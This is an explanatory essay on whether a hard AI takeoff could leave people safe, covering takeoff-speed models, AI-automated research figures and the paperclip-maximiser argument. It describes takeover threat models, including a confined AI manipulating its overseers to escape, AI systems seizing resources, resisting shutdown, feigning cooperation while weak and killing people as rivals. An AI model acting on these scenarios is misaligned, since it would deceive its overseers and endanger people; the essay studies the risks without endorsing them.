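# Human safety in a hard takeoff: a superintelligence with rapid control over matter

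## What a hard takeoff is and what the question asks

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field of thought. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) call the passage from a machine of roughly human ability to a superintelligence a takeoff, and they call it hard if it takes minutes, hours or days. A takeoff is healthy if it leaves people alive and still able to shape their future. Nobody has observed a hard takeoff. The question is whether one would be healthy if the resulting system could soon reshape physical matter.

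The usual scale of takeoff speeds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Most other writers use "hard" for what Bostrom calls "fast". Bostrom conceded that neither a moderate nor a fast takeoff has any precedent outside myth and religion.

How fast a takeoff happens is separate from when it begins. Machines could reach human ability in 2070 and far surpass it in an afternoon, or reach it next year and take another thirty years to do so. Most published forecasts concern the date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, found central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on computing power, and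 a median of 2047 in the latest large survey of experts. Those estimates don't show how long machines would then take to far surpass human ability. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that "slow" and "fast" lead policymakers to confuse the smoothness of progress with its date, and it offers "soft" and "hard" as one acceptable replacement.

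### Where the idea came from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how a takeoff could happen. He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument does not establish how long each generation of machines would take, which could be a decade or a second.

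In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He thought its trigger might surprise even the researchers involved, and guessed that a "Post-Human era" would begin a month or two later, or perhaps a day or two. He argued by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. A machine that ran such trials much faster still would leave people behind in the same way. The analogy is a reason to expect acceleration, but a weak reason to expect days rather than years, and Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to offer. He also doubted that Good's machine would be docile, and thought it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

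The phrase "hard takeoff" spread through mailing lists, above all that of the Extropians, who hoped technology would carry humans past their present limits. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks there arguing over Vinge's singularity, with Vinge taking part. By December 2001 the term had a glossary entry. In *Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS; input please*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) defined a hard takeoff as a singularity that takes hours or weeks rather than months or decades. He gave three reasons why AI was the likely route: an AI could quickly absorb enormous amounts of computing power, its basic elements switch far faster than neurons fire, and it could rewrite its own source code. Three days later, in *how shall the singularity take off?*, another member, Jones (2001), called the hard takeoff perhaps the best-known model and asked whether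 a misguided lesser AI might try to halt the growth and so turn it into a soft one.

Sources differ on how long a hard takeoff can last. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, set the limit at perhaps less than 100 hours and added that the transition must come without obvious precursors. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* extends "hard" to takeoffs that last months. This matters in practice because a legislature can pass a law in several months but can hardly convene in 100 hours. Human safety is an especially difficult question when "hard" has its narrow sense of minutes to days.

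In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the matter in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects them. ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.) Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team would use its tools to make better tools, and in 1968 it publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought this team was as well placed as any small group had ever been for a burst of self-feeding improvement, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

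Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not rewrite the minds of their users. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a system which improves its own methods of thought should either stall quickly or explode, because a pace that people could follow would require returns that diminish at exactly the right rate. He also declined to predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively. A reader named Phil objected that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions cannot rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing the asteroid's exact path. His reply works only if the range of human-speed outcomes is narrow, which depends on how much each improvement helps or hinders the next, and neither man had measured that effect.

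Bostrom's book brought the argument to a much wider readership in 2014, and the dispute continued afterward. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* recounts a September 2021 discussion in which Yudkowsky defended the hard view against the researcher Paul Christiano, who expects investment and ability to increase continuously. *What are the differences between a singularity*, a guide to these terms on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Christiano's "slow" takeoff as its example of a takeoff that is continuous but eventually becomes very fast.

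### Speed, power and goals

Strictly, a "hard takeoff" means only that a system's ability rises from human level to far beyond it within days. People usually add a claim about power, that the system can soon rearrange matter on a large scale, and a claim about goals, which in the hopeful version leave room for people. The familiar story of catastrophe assumes the same speed and power but goals that leave no room for people. People often tell it as though the speed implied both the power and the goals.

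Early in his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe a system's values and behaviour. He wrote that a single mind more powerful than anything else around could be quite friendly if it did not go about killing people or telling them what to do. Hanson reworded the sentence. A party's dominance does not determine how it will use its power.

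The answer to the safety question changes with each claim:

| Speed: superhuman within days | Power: soon reshapes matter | Goals: leave room for people | Prospect for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Worst case: little time to act and little to act with |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly safe, if the goals were right from the start |
| Yes | No | No | People may still be able to stop it |
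| No | Yes | No | Time to notice, test and correct before the system is too strong |

A superintelligence without physical power may still be dangerous. In 1993, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. A system with no machines of its own could likewise act through people who follow its suggestions. However, thinking faster does not speed up events in the physical world. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to sit in a cellar, think, and take over the world, when it would have to test its hypotheses like anyone else. Vinge's thought experiment shows that confinement may fail, but it does not establish how long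 the system would then need to gain control over matter.

Vinge's prisoner is also only a faster human. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. Faster thought alone could therefore fall short of superintelligence as defined above, and a fast but weak system might leave people more options than the word "takeoff" suggests.

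A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues only as a means to something else. For a student who wants to practise medicine, a place at medical school is an instrumental goal, and she would skip the school if she could have the skill and the licence without it. A machine whose final goal is to prove theorems might gather computers and electricity and take steps to stay switched on, though none of these would be a final goal. Such a machine could threaten people without hating them, if they stood in the way of something it needed as a means. The paperclip maximiser thought experiment relies on this idea. An aligned system is one whose goals fit what people want or would endorse. It may be hard to distinguish from a misaligned system by its early conduct, since both have reason to gather resources and to cooperate while they are weak.

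Bare survival is also a lower standard than health. A mailing list member described the hardest takeoff he knew of. In its last few minutes, an AI writes all its remaining software without human guidance, then moves every sentient creature into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. Yudkowsky (2002) replied that any superintelligence worthy of the name could do it. Everyone in the story is arguably alive, but it is hard to count the takeoff as healthy, because nobody chose the move and nobody would know there was anything to undo.

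### The window

The window opens when a hard takeoff begins, whether or not anyone has noticed, and closes when people can no longer change the outcome. Within that time, people have to notice the takeoff, decide what to do and act. The window may close well before the system is a full superintelligence, because people lose the ability to intervene as soon as the system can block whatever they would try.

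Vinge's 100 hours is a little over four days. A takeoff of that length beginning at six on a Friday evening would finish at ten on Tuesday night, and many of the people with authority to respond would be away from their desks for most of the first two and a half days. The system would also have far more thinking time than the people responding to it. At the million-to-one ratio of Vinge's prisoner, it would have nearly two years of thought for each minute that passed outside. Vinge picked that ratio as an illustration. Yudkowsky's glossary compares processors at 2 gigahertz with neurons at 200 hertz, which gives ten million to one, but that ratio compares components, and as another commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out, the brain makes up for slow parts by running many of them at once. The true ratio for a whole mind is unknown. Even at a thousand to one, the system would have almost three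 years to think while a committee deliberated for a day.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that in a gradual takeoff, it would become obvious that something terrifying was happening before the situation got out of hand. Developers could test systems slightly below human level, governments could get involved, and nobody would need to get everything right ahead of time. In a hard takeoff, they would. Any measure that needs human deliberation must either be quick enough to complete during the takeoff or be in place before it starts.

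Takeoffs could also differ in how much warning people get beforehand, which Vinge's definition treats as part of speed. In his 2005 talk he compared the onset to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought the event quite possibly beyond any rational planning. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* separated warning from speed. He argued that if the explosion cannot start until an AI can rewrite an AI textbook, people might have years or decades of warning, however abrupt the explosion is. They could plan during that time, even if planning during the explosion would be hopeless. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare contingency plans for AI scenarios that seem improbable, on the model of defence planning, and agree on observable triggers in advance. One trigger they suggest is the point at which AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

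## How fast intelligence could grow: Ord's model of 2026

The length of the window depends first on how fast a machine's intelligence can grow. Bostrom's book expressed that speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort spent on making the system more intelligent. At first it comes from the developers and from other researchers whose results they use, and later some of it may come from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain in intelligence requires. If a laboratory doubles its research effort while the remaining problems become twice as hard, progress continues at the same speed.

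Progress could keep accelerating once the system does much of the work of improving itself. Suppose an AI does all the research on its own successor, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like savings at compound interest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort only offsets the extra difficulty, and intelligence grows by the same amount each month. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. Much of the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about recalcitrance.

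Nobody had good measurements of either quantity when Bostrom was writing, so he and Müller asked for opinions. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent a questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They defined human-level AI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level AI, and a 75% chance within 30 years. On average, respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18%.

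Neither figure is an estimate of the danger of a hard takeoff. A respondent who gave 10% for two years should give at most 10% for a week, and the question about catastrophe assumed human-level machines but did not mention speed. The sample was also skewed, since about two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that the two men organised. Among the 29 who replied from a list of the most-cited AI researchers, the median for two years was 5% and the average for catastrophe was 8%.

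### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes a more mathematical approach. He starts from an equation that economists often use for this kind of feedback:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is some measure of the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. When r is 1, growth is exponential and A doubles at equal intervals. When r is greater than 1, A grows without limit as it approaches a definite date. For example, if r is 2, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, then A reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 8 after ten and a half months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first year.

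Ord calls this singular growth. The claim is that such a curve might fit well over a large range before growth reaches some limit, as exponential growth fits a bacterial colony until it runs out of food. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite.

Some growth outpaces every exponential without becoming infinite at a finite time. For example, if dA/dt equals A multiplied by its own logarithm, ability grows as an exponential of an exponential. Ord uses "super-exponential" for any growth that eventually overtakes every exponential, and singular growth is the extreme form of it. The economists' equation excludes the less extreme forms, because any r above 1, even 1.001, produces a singularity. The distinction matters for the window because singular growth fits an unlimited number of doublings into the last moments before a fixed date. Growth that is merely super-exponential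 can also be extremely fast, but each further gain still takes some time.

### Generation time

Equations like these treat feedback as continuous, but in practice ability rises in steps, because an AI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord compares this to the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them.

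The generation time is the time for one trip around the loop, and it depends on the kind of improvement. An AI might rewrite the software that surrounds a model in seconds. A better method for the model's initial training takes months, and a replacement for today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

Singular growth is impossible if the generation time is fixed, however much each generation improves on the last, because only a finite number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that singular growth requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient puzzle about infinitely many steps. Singular growth also requires the gains to add up to more than any fixed limit.

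The condition on gains is easier to meet. Gains can even shrink, as in the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, whose sum grows without limit. But if generation times follow the same series, with the first generation taking a year, the next half a year and the next a third of a year, the total time also grows without limit. There is then no singularity, even if each generation is astronomically better than its parent. If the times shrink only slightly faster than that, a singularity becomes possible with tiny gains.

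In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described an early version of the idea, imagining AI researchers that run on the chips they are improving. In Ord's retelling, the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings ends within four years. Ord offers this only as a toy model, because real chip-making has grown harder as it advanced and has needed ever more people and money.

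### Sixty days and eighty-four minutes

Suppose the first generation takes 30 days. The table shows how many days pass before later generations are ready if the generation time stays the same, if it halves each time, and if it halves but cannot fall below one day.

| Generation | Always 30 days | Halving each time | Halving, with a floor of one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
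| 5 | 150 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| 10 | 300 | 59.94 | 63.1 |
| 20 | 600 | 60, less 5 seconds | 73.1 |

If the generation time is constant, ten generations take 300 days. If it halves with each generation, all generations finish within 60 days, and those after the tenth take about 84 minutes in total. A person who first noticed the process at that stage would experience it as an explosion, although it had already been running for almost two months.

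Whether this counts as a hard takeoff depends on when in the sequence the system reaches human ability. If it starts there, the takeoff lasts 60 days, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. If it gets there at the tenth generation, the takeoff is very hard, but people have had weeks to see it coming, provided they knew what to look for. By day 45, only two new generations have appeared, and a casual observer would see a company that took less time to release its second model than its first. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would show the halving.

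A minimum generation time changes how growth ends in the model. Training runs and tests take time, and experiments on physical objects can take much longer. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that a takeoff driven by better software need not wait for new chip factories. The minimum could therefore be well below the years that new hardware takes.

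With a floor of one day per generation, the 84 minutes disappear. How much of the burst is left depends on the gain per generation, which hardly mattered without the floor. If "far beyond human" means a thousandfold increase on some scale of ability, and each generation doubles ability, ten generations are enough. The last five take five days, compared with a little under two days without the floor, so the floor rules out a takeoff in minutes but still allows a hard takeoff in days. If each generation adds only 10%, the same increase needs 73 generations and finishes after about 126 days.

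Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion could plausibly have several phases. Progress would start at the pace of human research, accelerate as machines took over and generation times fell, and then continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate once generation times reached their minimum. Eventually it would level off, perhaps well short of the theoretical limits of intelligence, because of limits in the hardware, the training data or the type of algorithm. He does not conclude that this would be safe. Even if automation only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

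### Why measurements cannot settle it

In the table, the halving sequence is the same with and without the floor through the fifth generation, so an observer with perfect records up to day 58 could not tell which one was under way. By day 60, the sequence without a floor has produced infinitely many generations, while the sequence with a floor has produced six.

Ord argues that whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, including the part that hasn't happened yet. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but never singular, though many readers of the economic models would infer a singularity from those first months. Slow early growth doesn't prove safety either, since later stages could make up for it. Ord still treats strong feedback over some range as limited evidence for an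 explosion, and weak feedback as limited evidence against one. Near the borderline, the measurements we have are too noisy to show which side a process is on.

The choice of measure adds to the problem. A popular one is the research organisation METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. A system that stopped making mistakes on that kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still learn slowly, lack creativity and fail at everything outside the test. A sharp rise on one measure could therefore reflect mastery of a particular set of tasks rather than superintelligence.

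### Byrnes's route: a new kind of AI

In Ord's model, AI systems build their own successors. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a sharp takeoff even without that. He believes that large language models, which learn mainly by imitating human text, will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually discover a different learning algorithm similar to the one in the human cortex. He takes the brain as proof that such an algorithm exists. The brain's algorithm is simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify, and humans used the same brain design that evolved on the savannah to invent farming, science and rockets.

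He guesses that training such a system to human level would take about one consumer graphics card, though he expects researchers to use about ten much stronger chips and finish in a couple of weeks. He expects getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and between zero and two calendar years. He doesn't rule out a single training run that passes both points within the same week. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that optimisation power would not need to rise.

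This matters for safety because it removes the weeks of warning in the halving example. Until shortly before the end, the new method would look like an obscure research project that does less than existing products. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train it, so governments could not keep track of it by watching large data centres. Byrnes put the discovery "probably" 5 to 25 years away. (He also expects such a system to be badly misaligned, which is a separate claim.)

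Byrnes argues for the speed mainly by asking what the bottleneck would be. If progress through the human range is slow, something must be slowing it. That obstacle must also be compatible with a system that already does impressive work, and he cannot think of one.

A commenter answered that efficiency is the bottleneck. The first working version of the algorithm might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, and improving it would take a while. Companies with huge clusters could run that version long before anyone could run an efficient one at home. The commenter therefore expected that, more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Developers might also combine early versions with language models, which would smooth the transition.

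The two also interpret AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch by playing against itself, differently. Byrnes notes that it needed very little extra work to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. The commenter estimated that the same step in Go would take about 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He added that chess and Go programs in general took many years to pass through the human range.

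They disagree mainly about whether a half-finished version of the new algorithm would be useful. If it would, the companies with the most hardware would have a strong reason to build it early, and people would get some warning. Byrnes thinks it would not, because any obstacle to superintelligence would also stop the system from doing impressive work. The commenter's view seems more likely, since most technologies are useful before they are efficient, but nobody can test it on an algorithm that does not exist.

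### AI research by AI in 2026

The feedback loop already exists, though people still do part of the work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large portions of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform.

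In Bostrom's terms, these figures concern optimisation power and do not measure recalcitrance. They are also self-reported. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, and other companies have no standard method for producing a comparable number. Experts also disagree about what such figures mean. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants' interpretations ranged from an approaching rapid acceleration to a mundane extension of existing software tools.

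A takeoff depends on how much faster research becomes as the AI improves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how large this effect must be for progress to keep accelerating with no additional people or computing power. They calculate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since coding agents appeared is about 9%, according to a rough estimate based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report. AI progress is not yet self-sustaining by this measure, but the economists think the feedback has been getting stronger and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

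Their model also shows how a real acceleration could stall. Suppose that two necessary parts of training a model cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until AI can improve the other part too. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Experiments could be such a bottleneck, because an AI with good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them. By one estimate they cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. For such reasons they reject Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion.

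The 9% is a local measurement of the kind Ord warns about, so it gives some reason to doubt that an explosion has begun but much less reason to doubt that one will. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a similar warning using the reproduction number, an idea from the study of epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that build up over successive development cycles, and when it is below 1 the effect dies away. A research process can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can occur while the number is below 1.

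Some of the people closest to the work take the possibility seriously. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the chance at 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He also co-wrote GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (28 September 2026) with a group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper points out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. It argues that this could compress years of progress into "months or less".

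That definition of an intelligence explosion is looser than a curve that goes to infinity. A large constant speed-up would satisfy it, and so would takeoffs far slower than a hard one. The group does not present even this version as certain. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the group accepts that hardware limits, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could slow an explosion or prevent it.

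## Why people might be used as material: the paperclip maximiser

A machine could become vastly more intelligent within days without hurting anyone. The best-known argument that people would nevertheless die uses the example of a machine that makes paperclips. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. It would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He suggested that well-meaning programmers could create such a system by making a big mistake in designing its goals. Bostrom used the example again in his 2014 book.

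The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI that does harm by pursuing a harmless goal without limit. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was describing an AI that already had molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds objects atom by atom, so he took its power over matter for granted.

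The argument needs four premises:

1. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.
2. More matter and energy would help to achieve almost any final goal.
3. Nothing in the system's goal protects people.
4. The system is able to take what it wants.

If all four premises are true, people lose whatever the system can use, including their land, their sunlight and their bodies. None of the premises is about speed, but a hard takeoff makes premise 4 easier to believe because people have less time to stop the system.

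### Intelligence, goals and resources

Bostrom (2012) defended the first two premises in *The Superintelligent Will*. He called premise 1 the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and final goals as independent, like two axes of a graph. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

A machine could be intelligent enough to plan superbly without realising that killing is wrong or that paperclips are pointless. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Even if some moral truths move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could lack whatever it takes to grasp them and still plan just as well.

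The thesis concerns what is possible, while the likelihood of bad goals is a separate dispute. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, points out that his replies to critics appeal to final goals that are overwhelming and stable. The argument would apply less well to a system with weak or shifting goals.

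Bostrom called the idea behind premise 2 the instrumental convergence thesis. It generalises the case of the theorem-proving machine that gathers computers and tries to stay switched on. Almost any final goal also gives a system reason to keep that goal, become more intelligent and improve its technology. A modest goal does not remove the incentive to gather resources. A machine that has to make just 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check the count, and then to check it again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the machine has no reason to stop unless checking has a downside or it has something better to do.

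He also allowed for exceptions. An agent without easy ways to gather and use resources may not find it worthwhile to acquire more, and the presence of equally powerful rivals complicates the reasoning in ways he thought nobody yet fully understood. Either exception could apply to a system early in a takeoff.

### Which premise the critics reject

Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which step of a similar argument he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and that a paperclip maximiser would have reason to use people's atoms. He did not believe that AI would gain ability very rapidly, which undermines premise 4, and he thought Hanson had won the debate with Yudkowsky. He found dangerous AIs plausible only because many governments would build them on purpose. One of his readers pointed out that this fits badly with what he had already accepted, because if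 nearly any goal leads to a conflict over resources, someone could make a dangerous AI by accident.

Another reader disputed premise 1. He argued that to understand other minds, a system might have to create conscious parts within itself, and that those parts might reflect on morality and take over the whole system. This is possible, but he gave no reason to expect it. Against premise 2, he quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another. Schmidhuber observed that people are much smarter than ants but don't exterminate them, except for the few that invade their homes. That exception matters here because if a system rebuilt the whole surface of the planet, everyone would be in the position of those few ants.

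The same reader gave each step of the argument even odds, multiplied them, and got about a 6% chance of a world-destroying superintelligence. He concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the steps are independent, and most people would worry a great deal about a 6% chance that the world will be destroyed.

*Humble Superintelligence* (2026) disputes premise 3 in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares. The paper accepts a significant chance of extinction, but argues that designers might make a superintelligence humble, cautious and multilateral. It also suggests that AIs might be humanity's worthy descendants, which disputes how bad the result would be but does not contradict any of the four premises.

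The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects premise 4. He argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so no one will gain a lasting decisive advantage (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). In a hard takeoff, competitors would have to catch up within days for his argument to hold. The paper, *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments of the podcast's guests, and found that on existential risk they differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic guests, both treated human extinction as unacceptable.

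In the discussion of Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant objected that the argument assumes a single AI in charge of the world. Another answered that several AIs could divide the resources and leave people out of the negotiations. A third compared the AIs to the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly while they conquered everyone else. Having several AIs therefore helps people only if at least one of them has a reason to take people's side.

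### Material, side effects and enemies

In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom wrote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." A system could kill people because they threaten it, because it can use the matter in their bodies, or as a side effect of something else it does. These three dangers differ greatly in size.

Eight billion people at about 60 kilograms each weigh roughly 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms in total. The Earth's crust has a mass of more than 10²² kilograms, so human bodies would add less than one part in 20 billion to the available material. They are even less useful for making paperclips, because an adult contains only three or four grams of iron. The iron in all human bodies would supply the world's steelworks for less than ten minutes. As fuel, the bodies would yield about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun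 in half a minute.

Soares replies that an indifferent system can take both people and asteroids, so all that matters is whether a body provides more resources than collecting it uses. That is correct if the system is completely indifferent, but the gain is so small that almost any reason to leave people alone would outweigh it. The danger in Yudkowsky's remark is therefore the weakest of the three dangers.

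Side effects are a greater danger than being used as material, because people depend on far more than the matter in their bodies. Soares's example is a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. If the shell blocked all sunlight from reaching the Earth, the surface would freeze, whether or not the system had any use for people. Christiano thought climate damage from very rapid industrial growth was more important and more plausible. Industry gives off heat, and if machines on the Earth released as much as the planet absorbs from sunlight, the average temperature would rise by roughly 50°C, without counting any change in clouds or ice. The machines would also need land, including land that now grows food.

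These deaths might come long after people had lost the chance to stop the system. It might take only a weekend to make itself unstoppable, then build a Dyson sphere over the following decades. People would still have sunlight for years, but they could not prevent its loss.

The system might also kill people because they are dangerous to it. Soares argues that humanity, having just built one superintelligence, could build another that might be a real rival to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching all of them forever. A participant in the discussion disputed this, estimating that several superintelligent guards for every person would use few resources compared with the food and energy the person needs anyway.

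Christiano's answer depends on how powerful the AI is. A very powerful AI could use less than a trillionth of its resources and still face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from people. A weaker one might have to make threats and carry them out, or might be unable to make itself safe without killing people. So people are most at risk of being killed as opponents while they could still defeat the AI.

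### The price of sparing people

At the Earth's distance, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with a radius of about 150 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres. The share it intercepts is therefore:

(6,400 ÷ 150,000,000)² ÷ 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output, so a system that collected all the rest could leave the Earth its sunlight and lose almost no energy.

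Christiano guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's total resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. In his view, sparing people would hold the AI back mainly by delaying it. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. If it then spread through space at a steady speed for ten billion years, starting a month late would reduce the volume it could reach by about one part in 40 billion, which is within his range.

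Christiano argued that with so small a share of resources at stake, even a slight preference about people would matter more to an AI than the resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. He expects an AI's values to be messy, like human values, and sees no good reason to be confident that they would include no concern for the civilisation that made it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than 99%.

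Another participant suggested that a system trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such a system would not create people if there were none, but it would avoid encroaching on those who already exist.

That sparing people would take few resources matters only if the system has some reason to spare them. Soares, too, found it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he doubted that this would save anyone, since the AI might prefer an improved imitation to the people who exist. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for his book with Yudkowsky, argues that an AI may act nicely 95% of the time for reasons that will not lead it to leave people anything later. Soares thinks giving an AI a small but genuine concern for people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

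An AI's slight concern for people would also have to survive the takeoff. One participant in the discussion expected that a goal that protects people at low intelligence would no longer serve their welfare at very high intelligence. If each new generation of AI had a 90% chance of keeping the concern intact, the chance of it lasting ten generations would be only about 35%. The odds may be better than that, because, as Bostrom's 2003 paper argues, a system that cares about something has a reason not to turn itself into one that doesn't. But he applied that reasoning to systems with a clearly identified top goal, while Christiano's hope rests on messy values, which may be easier to lose.

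### Sparing people in the first days

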